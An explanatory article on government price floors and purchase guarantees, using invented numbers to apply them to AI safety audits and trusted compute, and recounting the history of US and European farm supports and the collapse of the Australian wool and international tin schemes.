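# Government price floors and purchase guarantees for AI safety audits and trusted computing

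## How price floors and purchase guarantees work

A price floor is a minimum price that a public body enforces by law or backs with its own money. A purchase guarantee is a promise to buy, at a stated price, whatever producers can't sell to other customers, and the body that makes it is called a buyer of last resort. The United States has supported farm prices with such measures since the 1930s, and governments later adapted them to electricity, vaccines and minerals. They usually aim to keep producers in business, or to get them to invest, when market prices are too low or too unpredictable.

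Price floors and purchase guarantees could also be applied to two thin markets connected with the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The first is AI safety audits, which are independent examinations of an AI developer's systems, practices or safety claims against stated criteria. Audits are part of AI assurance, which covers the testing, evaluation and certification of AI systems. The second is trusted compute, which is computing capacity that meets stated security or verification requirements, or that its operator reserves for vetted users. No government appears to guarantee a price or a volume for AI audits. The nearest scheme in operation is Britain's advance commitment to buy new AI chips. The schemes with long track records are for grain, wool, tin, vaccines and power stations.

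### Price risk and volume risk

A firm that builds capacity faces both price risk, the chance that its product sells for less than the firm needed, and volume risk, the chance that it doesn't sell at all. Support schemes differ mainly in which risk they remove for the seller, and a government can easily spend a lot of money removing the wrong one.

The cheapest scheme for the state is a legal minimum price with no public money behind it. If the minimum is above the market-clearing price, where customers want exactly as much as sellers offer, customers buy less while sellers want to sell more, and sellers are left with what they can't sell. A legal minimum therefore protects the price of each unit sold but makes volume risk worse.

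If the government also promises to buy the surplus, it takes on the burden of the excess output and so carries both risks. The textbook chapter *Price Supports* calls this combination a price support. A buffer stock is a version in which an agency buys and stores a commodity when prices are low and sells it when they are high. *Commodity Price and Income Support Policies in Perspective*, an overview of American farm programmes by Langley, Reinsel and colleagues, explains that the agency's buying and selling prices have to sit on either side of the long-run market trend. If they are set too high, the agency only accumulates stock.

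Under a deficiency payment, the seller sells at the market price and the state pays the difference if that price is below a guaranteed one, so the state does not have to store anything. Langley and colleagues point out that under the programme Congress adopted in 1973, the American government knew the maximum payment rate in advance but not the actual rate. Accountants call this a contingent liability, a sum the state owes only if some event occurs, here a fall in price. The seller still has to find a customer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Bill Primer* (2026), a current American scheme called Price Loss Coverage partly separates payment from production. It pays on a farm's fixed historical acreage, regardless of what the farmer plants this year.

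Contracts for difference resemble deficiency payments, but money can flow in both directions. The *Energy Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) describe the British scheme for low-carbon electricity, which fixes a "strike price" for each unit of power and compares it with a reference price, a published figure meant to track the wholesale market. When the reference price is lower, a counterparty company pays the generator the difference. When it is higher, the generator pays the difference back. The generator thus gives up the extra income from high prices in exchange for a steady income, whereas a farmer with a deficiency payment keeps that extra income. The Low Carbon Contracts Company's *LCCC briefing on the CfD scheme* records generators returning money during a spell of high prices. Electricity suppliers fund the payments to generators and are likely to pass the cost to their customers.

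Generators must still sell their power into the market as usual, according to *Contracts for Difference (CfD)*, a guide from the British system operator NESO. They therefore keep the volume risk. The contract settles against the reference price, not the generator's own receipts, so a generator that sells for less than the reference price absorbs the shortfall.

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product, or to top up its price, once it meets a stated specification. It is meant for products that don't exist yet or that no one makes in quantity. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) analyses a basic design in which donors put a fund F in escrow and the supplier collects a subsidy s on each dose that a poor country buys. The money runs out after F ÷ s doses.

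The design addresses hold-up. A supplier spends heavily on research and a factory before negotiating a price. By then, the buyer knows that the money is gone and that the supplier will accept anything above the cost of making one more dose. A supplier who expects this won't build the factory. A promise made beforehand changes the bargain, but only if the donor can't take it back. Kremer and colleagues show that the basic design gives no incentive to invest if the donor remains free to spend the fund on something else.

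Two further details of their analysis matter for AI. The sponsor pays the subsidy only when a country chooses to buy the product and makes a small copayment. They describe this as a "kill switch" for products that meet the specification but turn out to be of little use. A fixed fund that earns interest also does not encourage a monopolist to build more capacity, because the firm can collect the same value slowly or quickly. When there are few suppliers, the sponsor therefore has to tie the money to a promised supply. Some contracts also guarantee the volume purchased. The American government, for example, agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses of its Covid-19 vaccine if regulators licensed or authorised it.

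| Instrument | What the public body or sponsor pays | Who carries price risk | Who carries volume risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum price | Nothing | Customers, on what they still buy | Seller |
| Purchase of surplus | Floor price × (supply at the floor − demand at the floor) | State | State |
| Deficiency payment | (Floor price − market-clearing price) × supply at the floor | State, below the floor | Seller |
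| Two-way contract for difference | (Strike price − reference price) × output sold; a receipt when negative | Counterparty below the strike price; seller gives up gains above it | Seller |
| Advance market commitment | Subsidy per unit × units bought, up to the fund | Sponsor, until the fund runs out | Supplier, unless the promise covers a fixed quantity |

### An invented market for audits

Suppose a country has a market for AI safety audits in which, to use made-up numbers, customers want 100 − 0.5P audits a year and auditors offer P − 50, where P is the price in thousands of pounds. The two quantities match at a price of £100,000, with 50 audits a year. The government decides that auditors should get £120,000 per audit. At that price, customers order 40 audits and auditors offer 70.

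With a bare legal floor, only 40 audits take place, ten fewer than before. A government that wanted more auditing has bought itself less.

If the state buys the surplus, it pays £120,000 × (70 − 40) = £3.6m for 30 audits that no private customer would buy at the floor price.

Under a deficiency payment, private customers buy all 70 audits at the price where 100 − 0.5P equals 70, which is £60,000. The state pays the remaining £60,000 on every audit, so the bill is (120 − 60) × 70 = 4,200, or £4.2m. *The Incidence of Agricultural Policy* (Alston and James, 2002) uses the same construction, in which customers and producers both gain and taxpayers pay the whole bill.

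Buying the surplus costs taxpayers less than the deficiency payment but can leave the country worse off, because a good part of each bill is a transfer from one group to another. Under the deficiency payment, taxpayers lose £4.2m, auditors gain £1.2m and customers gain £2.4m, for a net loss of £0.6m. Under the purchase scheme, taxpayers lose £3.6m, auditors gain the same £1.2m, and customers lose £0.9m because they pay more for fewer audits. If nobody uses the 30 surplus audits, the net loss is £3.3m. LibreTexts' *Price Support* works through a similar example for wheat, in which the government spends $32m, farmers gain $10m and society loses $28m.

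The comparison therefore depends largely on whether the surplus audits are useful. If each is worth £90,000 to the public, the two schemes come out equal. They could be worth that much, since a government could send the auditors to the developers that worried it most. But an audit needs a developer that is willing, or legally obliged, to open its systems, and without one the state pays for auditors who have no work to do.

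The example also shows that much of the support can go to work that would have happened anyway. Additionality is the supply that exists only because of the guarantee. Here it is 20 audits, since supply rises from 50 to 70. The deficiency payment costs £210,000 per additional audit and the purchase scheme £180,000, both well above the £120,000 floor.

These bills tend to grow because, as Alston and James stress, supply responds more strongly the longer producers have to adjust. Suppose that after some years auditors have trained enough staff to offer 2P − 150 audits, which still gives 50 at the old price of £100,000. At the floor they now offer 90. Buying the surplus costs £6m. The deficiency payment costs £9m, because the private price has to fall to £20,000 to clear the market. These figures assume that the government knows both the supply and demand curves. Valuing a guarantee when future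 prices are uncertain requires further tools.

### When too few people buy

This arithmetic cannot establish whether 50 audits is too few. The case for public money depends on some reason why private customers buy fewer audits than would be worthwhile if the benefits to everyone were counted.

Harm to outsiders is the most familiar such reason. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a deal. If a developer doesn't have to pay when its faulty AI system injures people it never dealt with, it will weigh the price of an audit only against its own savings. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats AI risk as a market failure partly because firms leave such costs out of their prices. In the invented market, suppose each audit spares outsiders £60,000 of harm. Then 70 audits is the right number, because the seventieth costs £120,000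 to carry out and is worth £60,000 to its customer and £60,000 to outsiders. Counting the avoided harm turns the deficiency payment's apparent £0.6m loss into a £0.6m gain. At £30,000 of avoided harm per audit, the scheme breaks even.

Customers may also hold back because they can't tell what they are buying. An audit is close to a pure credence good, meaning one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after the purchase. A clean report may mean that the system is sound or that the auditor was careless. Customers who can't tell the difference won't pay extra for care, so careful auditors lose business to quick ones. Tomei and colleagues see auditing as a way for firms to build trust with investors, customers and regulators, but those groups then have the same doubt about the auditor. The problem is worse when the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An appendix of *Frontier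 AI Auditing* (2026) covers the risks of this arrangement and the alternatives to it. A price floor alone doesn't solve the problem, because careless auditors also receive the £120,000, so a guarantee needs a quality standard and someone to check that auditors meet it.

A temporary guarantee could also help a firm with high fixed costs through its early years and then lapse. An auditing firm might spend £1m a year on secure facilities and specialist staff, however many audits it does, plus £40,000 on each audit. At ten audits a year, it must charge £140,000 for each to cover its costs. At 50, it must charge £60,000. If customers will pay up to £100,000, the firm needs at least 17 audits a year to be viable, and it may never get that many.

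Demand may also be low because the product isn't worth its cost. If audits catch few faults, or only faults that developers would have caught themselves, customers are right not to buy them, and a guarantee pays auditors to keep producing reports of little value. A small market doesn't by itself justify a floor, because sales would look the same under any of these explanations. Supporters of public funding should be able to identify who benefits without paying and roughly by how much, or show what the average cost would be at a larger scale.

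### Why audits and computing hours are not like grain

Farm price schemes lean on two convenient facts about grain. It keeps, and one bushel of a given grade is as good as another.

Computing time can't be stored. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, a study of how to price the running of AI models, starts from the fact that an idle hour on an accelerator, the specialised chip that runs them, can't be recovered. Idle hours are normal because providers size their fleets for the busiest time of day. With the demand pattern of one public marketplace, such a fleet would run at 69% of capacity on average. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, also classes cloud computing with electricity as non-storable. An agency could stockpile chips instead, but Xing puts the gap between hardware generations at 18 to 24 months, so the chips would lose value in storage.

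A buffer stock of computing hours is therefore impossible, and a buyer of last resort must use each hour as it becomes available or pay for hours that go unused. Flexible demand offers a partial remedy. Zhu observes that much of the demand for computing can wait, since evaluations, document processing and overnight runs of AI agents need only meet a deadline. A public body with a long queue of safety tests could use spare hours at modest cost, but without such a queue it would be paying for idle machines.

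An auditor's working time can't be stored either, and a finished audit can soon go out of date. It describes one developer's system at one date, and the developer may change that system the following month, so the agency can't sell the audit later to a different customer. Audits also aren't interchangeable. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out a scale of "AI Assurance Levels", and an audit at one level can't substitute for an audit at another.

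If no two audits are alike, any scheme that needs a reference price is hard to run, because there is no going rate to publish. A deficiency payment would have to be calculated from the price on the invoice. Under a £120,000 guarantee, the auditor and developer could then invoice £20,000 for an audit worth £60,000 to the developer, and the state would pay £100,000 instead of £60,000. A flat subsidy per audit removes that incentive, but it no longer guarantees a price.

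The market for ordinary computing time is much more developed. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced futures contracts in May 2026 that settle against indices of chip rental prices, and a rival exchange announced its own plan in September. The CME plan uses one hour of Nvidia's H100 chip at a stated numerical precision as its standard unit and converts time on other chips into it.

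### What is scarce about trusted compute

Demand for AI computing in general is not weak. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) cites projections that data centres could use up to 12% of American electricity by 2028, and *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) relies on a liquid rental market for H100 chips at $2.40 an hour. A guarantee covering all AI computing would mainly benefit operators who already have customers.

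Security for AI systems may lack customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in the last part of its *Compute in America* series that American AI firms spend too little on defending their systems against hackers backed by foreign states. The same externality applies here, because a firm that pays for serious protection risks falling behind its rivals, while the public bears much of the damage if a powerful model is stolen. IFP proposes that the government offer faster permits and help with financing power plants in return for security commitments, rather than a price floor.

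A government that wanted to use a price guarantee would have to decide how much of each hour's cost to cover. Suppose a secure hour costs $3.00 to supply, again an invented figure, but customers will pay only the ordinary $2.40. A payment of 60 cents would close the gap, while a promise to buy whole hours at $3.00 would expose the state to five times that amount for each hour that goes unsold. Capacity reserved for vetted users is a harder case because the operator has to turn ordinary customers away. If the vetted users don't turn up, the operator loses the $2.40 it could have earned on the open market, so a 60-cent top-up will not persuade it to hold the machines.

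## Farm price supports in the United States and Europe

Grain can be stored, so farmers can pledge it as security for loans, and in the United States these loans serve as a price floor. The lender is the government-owned Commodity Credit Corporation (CCC). It has financed farm programmes since 1933 but has no staff of its own, so employees of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) do its work (Stubbs, *The Commodity Credit Corporation (CCC)*, 2021).

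### A loan that acts as a floor

The loans are nonrecourse, meaning the lender must accept the pledged crop as full repayment if the borrower chooses to hand it over. The Congressional Research Service gives an example using the 2026 loan rate for corn, $2.42 a bushel. A farmer with 10,000 bushels in storage borrows $24,200 for nine months and can't sell the corn until he or she repays the loan. If corn is selling for $5.00 a bushel, the farmer repays the loan with interest and sells the crop for $50,000.

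Suppose instead that the local price drops to $2.30, so the corn is worth $23,000. The farmer can surrender the corn and keep the $24,200, or pay back $23,000 in cash and keep the corn. Either way, USDA waives the interest, and the farmer is $1,200 better off than a neighbour who took no loan and sold at $2.30. In effect, the farmer holds a free option to sell to the government at $2.42.

Before the 1980s, a borrower had to repay the loan in full or forfeit the crop. At a loan rate of $2.42, for example, few farmers would sell their corn for $2.30, so crops went into government stores and the market price stayed close to the loan rate. Market prices were below loan rates for long periods in the 1950s, 1960s and 1980s. Farmers based their planting on the loan rate, and the government built up large and expensive stocks. In the 1980s, Congress let farmers repay at the market price, which made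 the loan work much like a deficiency payment. The farmer still gets $2.42, but the corn stays on the market and its price can fall.

The corn floor is now too low to matter in most years, since the 2025 crop sold for about $4.21 on average. Between 2018 and 2025, farmers borrowed about $6.5bn a year under the programme. Over that period they received about $334m in loan gains and equivalent payments, and forfeited crops worth about $71m.

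### The American dairy surplus

The US price floor for milk was high enough to affect the market. Fresh milk spoils within days, so USDA supported its price by buying cheese, butter and nonfat dry milk. Under a 1949 law, it bought any quantity that met its specifications, at a price that covered the support price of the milk plus an allowance for processing. Because dairies could always sell to USDA at that price, they could afford to pay farmers roughly the support price.

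The same law set support at 75% to 90% of "parity", the price that would give farm goods the same buying power over other goods as they had in 1910–14. Parity rose with general inflation even as better breeding and feeding made milk cheaper to produce. By 1980, GAO, the audit office of Congress, was reporting that the support programme was considered the main cause of the surpluses.

The figures below come from GAO's *Effects And Administration Of The 1984 Milk Diversion Program* (1985), and the fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

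| Year | Milk farmers sold (bn lb) | Government purchases (bn lb) | Left for other customers (bn lb) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 120.9 | 2.1 | 118.8 | 1.8% |
| 1980 | 126.2 | 8.8 | 117.4 | 7.0% |
| 1981 | 130.7 | 12.9 | 117.8 | 9.8% |
| 1982 | 133.5 | 14.3 | 119.2 | 10.7% |
| 1983 | 137.7 | 16.8 | 120.8 | 12.2% |

Farmers sold 16.7bn pounds more milk in 1983 than in 1979, and extra government purchases absorbed 88% of the increase. Yearly spending on purchases rose from $247m to $2.7bn. Storage and transport costs rose from $23m to $149m, and by the end of fiscal year 1983 the government held dairy products worth about $4.2bn.

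USDA sold some of the stock and gave some away. In December 1981 President Reagan released 30 million pounds of cheese for distribution to the poor, about 6% of the 486 million pounds that the CCC held that June, according to GAO's *Storage Cost Data on CCC-Owned Dairy Commodities* (1981). Donations reduce a surplus by less than the amount given away, because people who receive free cheese buy less of it.

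Congress also acted to lower the support price. The 1981 farm bill ended its link to parity, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the programme, noted at the time. From September 1982 the law set the price at $13.10 per hundred pounds of milk, and Congress lowered it to $12.60 in late 1983.

Alongside that cut, Congress tried paying farmers to produce less. The Milk Diversion Program ran for 15 months from January 1984 and paid farmers $10 for every hundred pounds that their sales fell below their level in a past base period. About 38,000 of the country's 200,000 commercial dairy farmers joined. A levy of 50 cents per hundred pounds on all milk sales covered most of the $955m in payments.

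The contracts called for a cut of 7.5bn pounds of milk in 1984, which at $10 per hundred pounds comes to $750m. GAO estimated that the programme kept only 4.4bn to 4.8bn pounds out of the surplus that year. Each hundred pounds of actual reduction therefore cost between $15.60 and $16.90, when the government could have bought the same milk, already processed, for $13.82. The programme still saved taxpayers money, but only because dairy farmers were paying the levy.

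Much of the waste came from the choice of base period. Farmers could measure their cuts against 1982 or the average of 1981 and 1982, so those who had already shrunk their herds in 1983 had the most reason to sign up. GAO traced $220m of the payments to reductions made before the programme began. A bonus for "additional" AI safety audits, counted from a past year's total, would have the same weakness, because it would appeal most to auditing firms that had already grown.

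Cheating was easy too. Farmers could sell milk outside the usual channels or credit it to someone else, and one participant who did this stood to collect about $69,000 for cuts that never happened. Participants had to certify that the cows they removed went to slaughter, export or another participant, but dairy cows usually carried no permanent identification, and a buyer could start milking them again.

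A later programme paid farmers to give up their whole herds. It cost $1.8bn, a third of it from farmers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Payments Program Trims Dairy Production*, and federal purchases fell from 13.2bn pounds in 1985 to 6.7bn in 1987. The support price was also falling in those years, so it is hard to say how much the buyout achieved by itself. GAO's *Dairy Programs* (1993) credited the buyout and the price cuts together with saving the government $8.5bn, at a cost to producers of about $2.3bn. GAO's *Federal Dairy Programs* (1991) had described the diversion scheme and the buyout as short-term solutions. This is unsurprising, since any farmer who stayed in business could expand again if the price was attractive.

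### European butter and grain

The European Economic Community ran a similar system from the 1960s. Ministers agreed on an intervention price each year, and national agencies had to buy butter, milk powder and grain of adequate quality at about that price. Levies on imports kept cheaper foreign food out. When traders exported the surplus, the Community paid them the difference between its own price and the world price.

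By 1986 the agencies held more than a million tonnes of butter, some of which the Community later sold to the Soviet Union at a steep discount. The Community had already capped milk output in 1984 by giving each country a quota and charging a levy on production above it. The quotas, which lasted until 2015, limited spending, which open-ended purchasing could not do, but they also turned the right to produce milk into an asset. In countries that allowed farmers to trade quota, new producers had to buy or lease it from existing ones.

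A 1992 reform lowered Europe's intervention price for cereals by about a third over three years and compensated farmers with payments per hectare. In 2003 the European Union combined most of its farm support into a single payment that did not depend on what or how much a farm produced.

Intervention buying continues as a safety net at much lower prices, about €101 a tonne for wheat under rules from 2013. Even a low floor can lead to large purchases. When milk prices slumped between 2015 and 2017, the agencies bought about 380,000 tonnes of skimmed milk powder, which took them until 2019 to sell.

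Paying farmers regardless of how much they produced solved Europe's problem because Europe wanted them to produce less. A government that subsidises AI safety audits presumably wants more of them, so it has to tie its money to completed audits, or at least to capacity that auditors keep ready, and accept some risk of a surplus.

### Price Loss Coverage in numbers

The United States has moved part of the way in the European direction with Price Loss Coverage (PLC), which pays on a farm's historical acreage of each crop, or "base acres". Reid and Ifft (2026), in *National Estimated 2025 Price Loss Coverage Payments to be paid October 2026*, give the formula:

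Payment = (effective reference price − national average market price) × payment yield × base acres × 85%

Each farm's payment yield is also a fixed historical figure. If the market price drops below the CCC's loan rate, the formula uses the loan rate instead, which caps the payment.

In a budget law of July 2025, for example, Congress raised the statutory reference price of wheat from $5.50 to $6.35 a bushel. The effective price can be up to 15% higher if the market has been strong. USDA tests this by taking five years of market prices, dropping the highest and the lowest, and multiplying the average of the other three by 88%. For the 2025 harvest, the USDA Farm Service Agency (2026) lists those three prices as $5.05, $7.63 and $6.96, which give $5.76. That is below $6.35, so the statutory price applied. Wheat from that harvest sold for $5.06 on average, so the payment rate was $1.29 a bushel.

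With a shortfall of $1.29 a bushel, a farm with 500 base acres of wheat and a payment yield of 41 bushels an acre, about the national average, is due $1.29 × 41 × 500 × 0.85 = $22,478. An automatic budget cut of 5.7% reduces this to about $21,200. Under the old statutory price of $5.50, the shortfall would have been 44 cents, so most of the payment results from Congress raising that price.

The Congressional Budget Office's *USDA Farm Programs* (2026) puts the country's wheat base at 61.8 million acres. If every acre is in Price Loss Coverage (PLC), as the budget office assumed for 2025, the government is guaranteeing the price of about 2.15bn bushels, more than the 1.99bn that American farmers were expected to harvest. Each ten-cent fall in the market price adds roughly $215m to the government's bill.

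Forecasts can easily be wrong by more than that. In February 2026 the budget office expected that year's wheat crop to sell for $5.35 a bushel, which implied a payment of $1.00. By June the USDA Farm Service Agency was projecting a price of $6.00 and a payment of 35 cents.

Total spending is just as uneven. The Congressional Budget Office projected PLC payments of $294m in fiscal year 2026 and $15.4bn in 2027, when payments for the 2025 crops fall due, and $95bn in total over the eleven years to 2036. In October 2026 USDA (2026) announced a record $13.8bn for the 2025 crops, including payments from a related programme linked to crop revenue. The 2025 law as a whole adds an estimated $66bn to agricultural programmes over ten years, according to Tidgren's *Reviewing the Agricultural Provisions in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*.

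A price guarantee can be expected to cost money even when the forecast price is above the guaranteed one. For the 2028 corn crop, the budget office expects a market price of $4.15 and a reference price of $4.10. Farmers would receive nothing at those prices, yet the projections include about $2.3bn of PLC payments for corn in the year when payments for that crop fall due. This is because the actual price could fall well below the forecast, and the government pays when it does but collects nothing when the price is high. Anyone who budgets for a floor under audit fees or computing prices using only the expected price will therefore underestimate its cost.

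### Who ends up with the money

The farm in the example receives about $42 per base acre. A tenant farmer could offer up to $42 an acre in extra rent and be no worse off than without the programme, and if enough tenants compete for the land, the landlord ends up with the whole payment. According to economic theory, including the work of Alston and James, support flows to whoever owns the input that is hardest to expand, which in farming is usually land.

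Tenants seem to do better than this in practice. Barrett Kirwan's *The Incidence of U.S. Agricultural Subsidies on Farmland Rental Rates* (2009) measured how rents responded to changes in American payments during the 1990s. Landlords captured about 25 cents of each extra dollar, and tenants kept the rest. Kirwan attributes this to weak competition for rented land in many places, and landlords took more where competition was stronger. Leases are also slow to change, so the landlords' share may grow with time.

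In an audit market, the counterpart of land would be the scarcest input, perhaps experienced evaluators or a limited number of licences. Most of the money from a guarantee could then go to higher pay for people already doing audits.

Large farms collect more because payments rise with acreage. In Europe, about 80% of direct payments have gone to about 20% of recipients. The United States limits what one person or legal entity can receive from PLC and its sister programme. The limit for 2025 was $160,000, according to KSAL's *Record Payments For Crop Year Revenue and Price Safety Net Programs*. At the 2025 wheat rate, a farm with average yields needs more than 3,500 base acres to reach it. Gains on CCC loans have had no limit since the 2018 farm bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, some policymakers want tighter limits so that the programmes stop encouraging large farms to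 absorb small ones, while others see no reason to penalise farms for being efficient.

### Why supports last

When buyers expect a subsidy to continue, they pay more for land that qualifies for it. The original owner gains from the higher price. The next owner has paid for the subsidy in the price of the land, so they earn only an ordinary return and would lose money if Congress abolished it. Gordon Tullock described this problem in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975).

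American law makes price supports even harder to end. Congress passes farm programmes for a few years at a time, and when one expires, the 1949 dairy law applies again. In 1985 GAO warned that if Congress did nothing, the milk support price would rise 40% during a surplus, from $11.60 to the $16.22 set by the old law's parity formula. Opponents of the programme therefore couldn't end price supports by blocking a new bill, because the old law would have raised the price.

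Congress tried to automate changes to the milk support price. A 1985 law included a "supply-demand adjuster" that based them on the expected surplus. Congress suspended the adjuster in 1988 because of a drought, according to GAO.

Base acres have proved similarly hard to take away. Some date from plantings in the 1980s, and critics want a compulsory update to match what farms grow now. The 2025 law instead let USDA add up to 30 million acres to the existing 274 million. Iowa farms gained 1.49 million base acres and lost none, according to KIOW's *Area Farmers Face Key Decisions* (2026).

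### Insurance or income

Defenders of price supports argue that private insurance and futures contracts don't protect farmers well enough against falling prices. A private insurer can cover hail because hail hits only a few farms at a time, but a fall in the price of wheat hits every wheat farm at once and could bankrupt the insurer. Futures contracts let a farmer fix the price of the next harvest or two, but they are little help with a tractor or a field that takes ten years to pay off. Defenders say that without some protection, a brief period of low prices will close farms that would have been viable in the long term. Supporters of the 2025 increases in reference prices added that the old ones no longer covered the cost of inputs, as an economist at Mississippi State University Extension put it.

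This is a good argument for a floor that pays out in unusually bad years, but a weaker one for the wheat programme, where the reference price is above the projected market price in every year to 2036. A policy that is expected to pay every year is an income supplement, even if it also reduces risk. PLC is also a clumsy form of insurance because its payments do not depend on a farm's own harvest. A farmer who loses the crop to drought in a year of high prices gets nothing from it.

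Farmers pay no fee for PLC, so its popularity is weak evidence of how much they value the protection. Dairy farmers, by contrast, pay premiums for higher levels of cover under their current scheme, Dairy Margin Coverage, which makes up the shortfall when the gap between milk prices and feed costs gets too small. The Congressional Budget Office expects the scheme to pay out about $4.3bn between 2026 and 2036 and to collect about $770m in premiums, or 18% of the payments.

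## The collapse of the wool and tin support schemes

The Australian wool and international tin schemes both used buffer stocks to support prices, and both spent all their money defending a price that the market wouldn't support. Australian woolgrowers funded their own price floor, the Reserve Price Scheme, through a levy on every sale. It began in 1970 and seemed to work for most of two decades, but it collapsed in February 1991 with about a year's production in store. The International Tin Council, through which 22 governments supported the price of tin, ran out of money in October 1985.

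### The wool scheme before 1987

Growers voted against a price floor in 1951 and 1965. Low prices at the end of the 1960s gave its supporters another chance, and in 1970 the government introduced a reserve price that officials could adjust with the market. In September 1974 it switched to a firm floor and, in return, made growers pay 5% of their gross receipts from shorn wool into a support fund.

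The Australian Wool Corporation, a public body dominated by growers, bought wool that would otherwise have sold below the floor and resold it when prices were higher. If its fund ran out, it could borrow against its stock of wool. *Counting the Cost*, by Abbott and Merrett, reconstructs the results from the corporation's accounts. The corporation bought about 1.4m bales in 1974–75, had paid off its debt by 1979 and had sold most of the wool by 1981.

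Until 1987, a government minister set the floor price after consulting the corporation, growers and the government's own agricultural economists. A law passed that year gave the decision to the corporation, in consultation with the Wool Council, the growers' lobby. The minister could step in only if the two disagreed. Richardson (2001) writes in *The politics and economics of wool marketing, 1950–2000* that it is hard to imagine a more powerful incentive to agree. Richardson gave economic advice to the corporation's board at the time and later ran the agencies that sold its stock, so his account is partly a defence of his own side. The government continued to guarantee the corporation's debts after the law changed.

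### Raising the floor

The average price of wool went from 533 Australian cents a kilogram in 1985–86 to 1,003 cents in 1987–88. Part of the rise came from a fall in the Australian dollar, which the government had floated in 1983. The floor price rose with the market, from 508 cents in July 1986 to 645 cents in June 1987 and 870 cents in June 1988.

The support fund held A$1.8bn by June 1989, and growers wanted to know why they were still paying a levy into it. According to Richardson, their leaders could either cut the levy or raise the price floor, and they chose to raise the floor. The industry's promotional body, the International Wool Secretariat, helped persuade them that advertising had permanently raised the price of wool. They should have been worried by the Secretariat's statistics, because over 12 years its estimates of world consumption of clothing wool exceeded estimated production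 by about 8m bales, far more than anyone had held in stock. The corporation's economists had recommended smaller increases as early as 1984, but the board had rejected their advice.

The high guaranteed price made wool safer to produce than other farm products. In 1989 the economists forecast that output would rise by 5%, which the board considered too high. Helped by good seasons, output rose by 19% to a record. Textile mills had been willing to use wool at about three times the price of synthetic fibre. The new floor kept wool at five to seven times that price, which gave mills a strong reason to blend in cheaper fibres. Then demand from the Soviet Union and China collapsed, and a world recession followed.

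The table uses Abbott and Merrett's figures. A negative net debt means that the corporation had more cash than borrowings.

| Year to June | Floor (cents per kg) | Purchases (A$m) | Stock at year end (bales) | Net debt (A$m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 508 | 241 | 381,520 | −309 |
| 1988 | 645 | 6 | 9,203 | −55 |
| 1989 | 870 | 178 | 188,278 | −207 |
| 1990 | 870 | 2,590 | 3,064,693 | 1,157 |
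| 1991 | 700, until February | 3,174 | 4,618,597 | 2,444 |

Purchases in 1989–90 alone cost more than the fund had built up in 15 years. In the same season the corporation refunded A$209m of old levies to growers, because it had promised to return money it didn't need.

By then most of the industry believed that the floor must never fall. The minister cut it to 700 cents from July 1990 anyway, which showed buyers that it could fall again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fixed Price for Wool Abandoned*, they boycotted sales because they thought Australia couldn't afford to hold the price. The government abandoned the floor on 11 February 1991. *The collapse of the Australian wool reserve price scheme* (Bardsley, 1994) records that wool dropped overnight from 700 cents to 430. One large textile manufacturer, which had heard shortly before that the floor was "immutable", claimed to have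 lost A$40m.

### Ten years of selling

Disposing of the wool took until 2001. The first agency in charge refused to sell below a four-month moving average of auction prices. It sold 600,000 bales in 1991–92 but only about 120,000 the following season, because the rule restricted its sales when the market weakened.

The government then imposed a fixed timetable, under which the new agency could deliver no more than 192,000 bales a quarter, even when prices rose above 800 cents in 1994–95. Richardson estimates that it could have sold another 500,000 to 1m bales. In October 1998 ministers froze sales to help growers. The government put the cost of the freeze at A$8m to A$10m a quarter, according to an Australian Senate inquiry. By 2000, interest and storage had cost as much as the remaining wool was likely to fetch.

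Over its life, the scheme bought wool for A$9.54bn and sold it for A$7.67bn. Abbott and Merrett add A$645m of net interest and A$1.08bn for storage and administration, for a total loss of A$3.59bn. Growers bore most of this loss, and taxpayers spent perhaps another A$1bn on emergency measures such as payments to reduce flocks.

### The International Tin Council

The tin council administered six successive agreements between producing and consuming countries from 1956. It set a floor and a ceiling for the price, and its buffer stock manager bought tin near the floor and sold it near the ceiling. When that wasn't enough, the council limited exports from its producing members. Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, argues that the agreements shifted over time from steadying the price for everyone to raising it for producers in poor countries.

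In 1981, during a severe recession, the world used only 85% as much tin as it produced. The International Tin Council still raised its price range, and it imposed export limits the next year. Its members cut their exports by almost 40%, but Brazil, which had the lowest mining costs in the world and had never joined, increased its exports by more than half in 1984 alone. Smugglers in South-East Asia supplied about as much again. Bolivia, a major producer, had left, and the council's share of world production fell from 74% in 1980 to 52% in 1984.

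The manager bought about 61,000 tonnes of tin between 1982 and 1984, first with members' contributions and then with bank loans secured on the tin. He also signed contracts to buy tin months ahead, which took metal off the market for little money up front. These purchases held up the price of tin and therefore the value of what he had pledged to the banks, which let him buy more. Mallory compares this to a pyramid scheme.

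Exchange rates made the price floor harder to defend. The council set the floor in Malaysian ringgits, which followed the US dollar, but borrowed and traded in pounds. As the dollar rose against the pound, the floor went from about £7,000 a tonne in 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985. When the pound recovered that spring, the sterling price of tin fell, and the banks asked for more tin as security than the manager could supply.

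The council's executive chairman warned members in May 1985 that it could become insolvent. Canada suggested a lower floor, but Malaysia opposed this and had enough votes to block it alone. In October the banks froze the council's credit, and on the 24th the manager stopped buying. Auditors put the council's liabilities at £897m. The market had to absorb about 120,000 tonnes of tin, or eight months of world consumption, and by March 1986 the price was below £4,000 a tonne. Bolivia laid off more than 20,000 miners.

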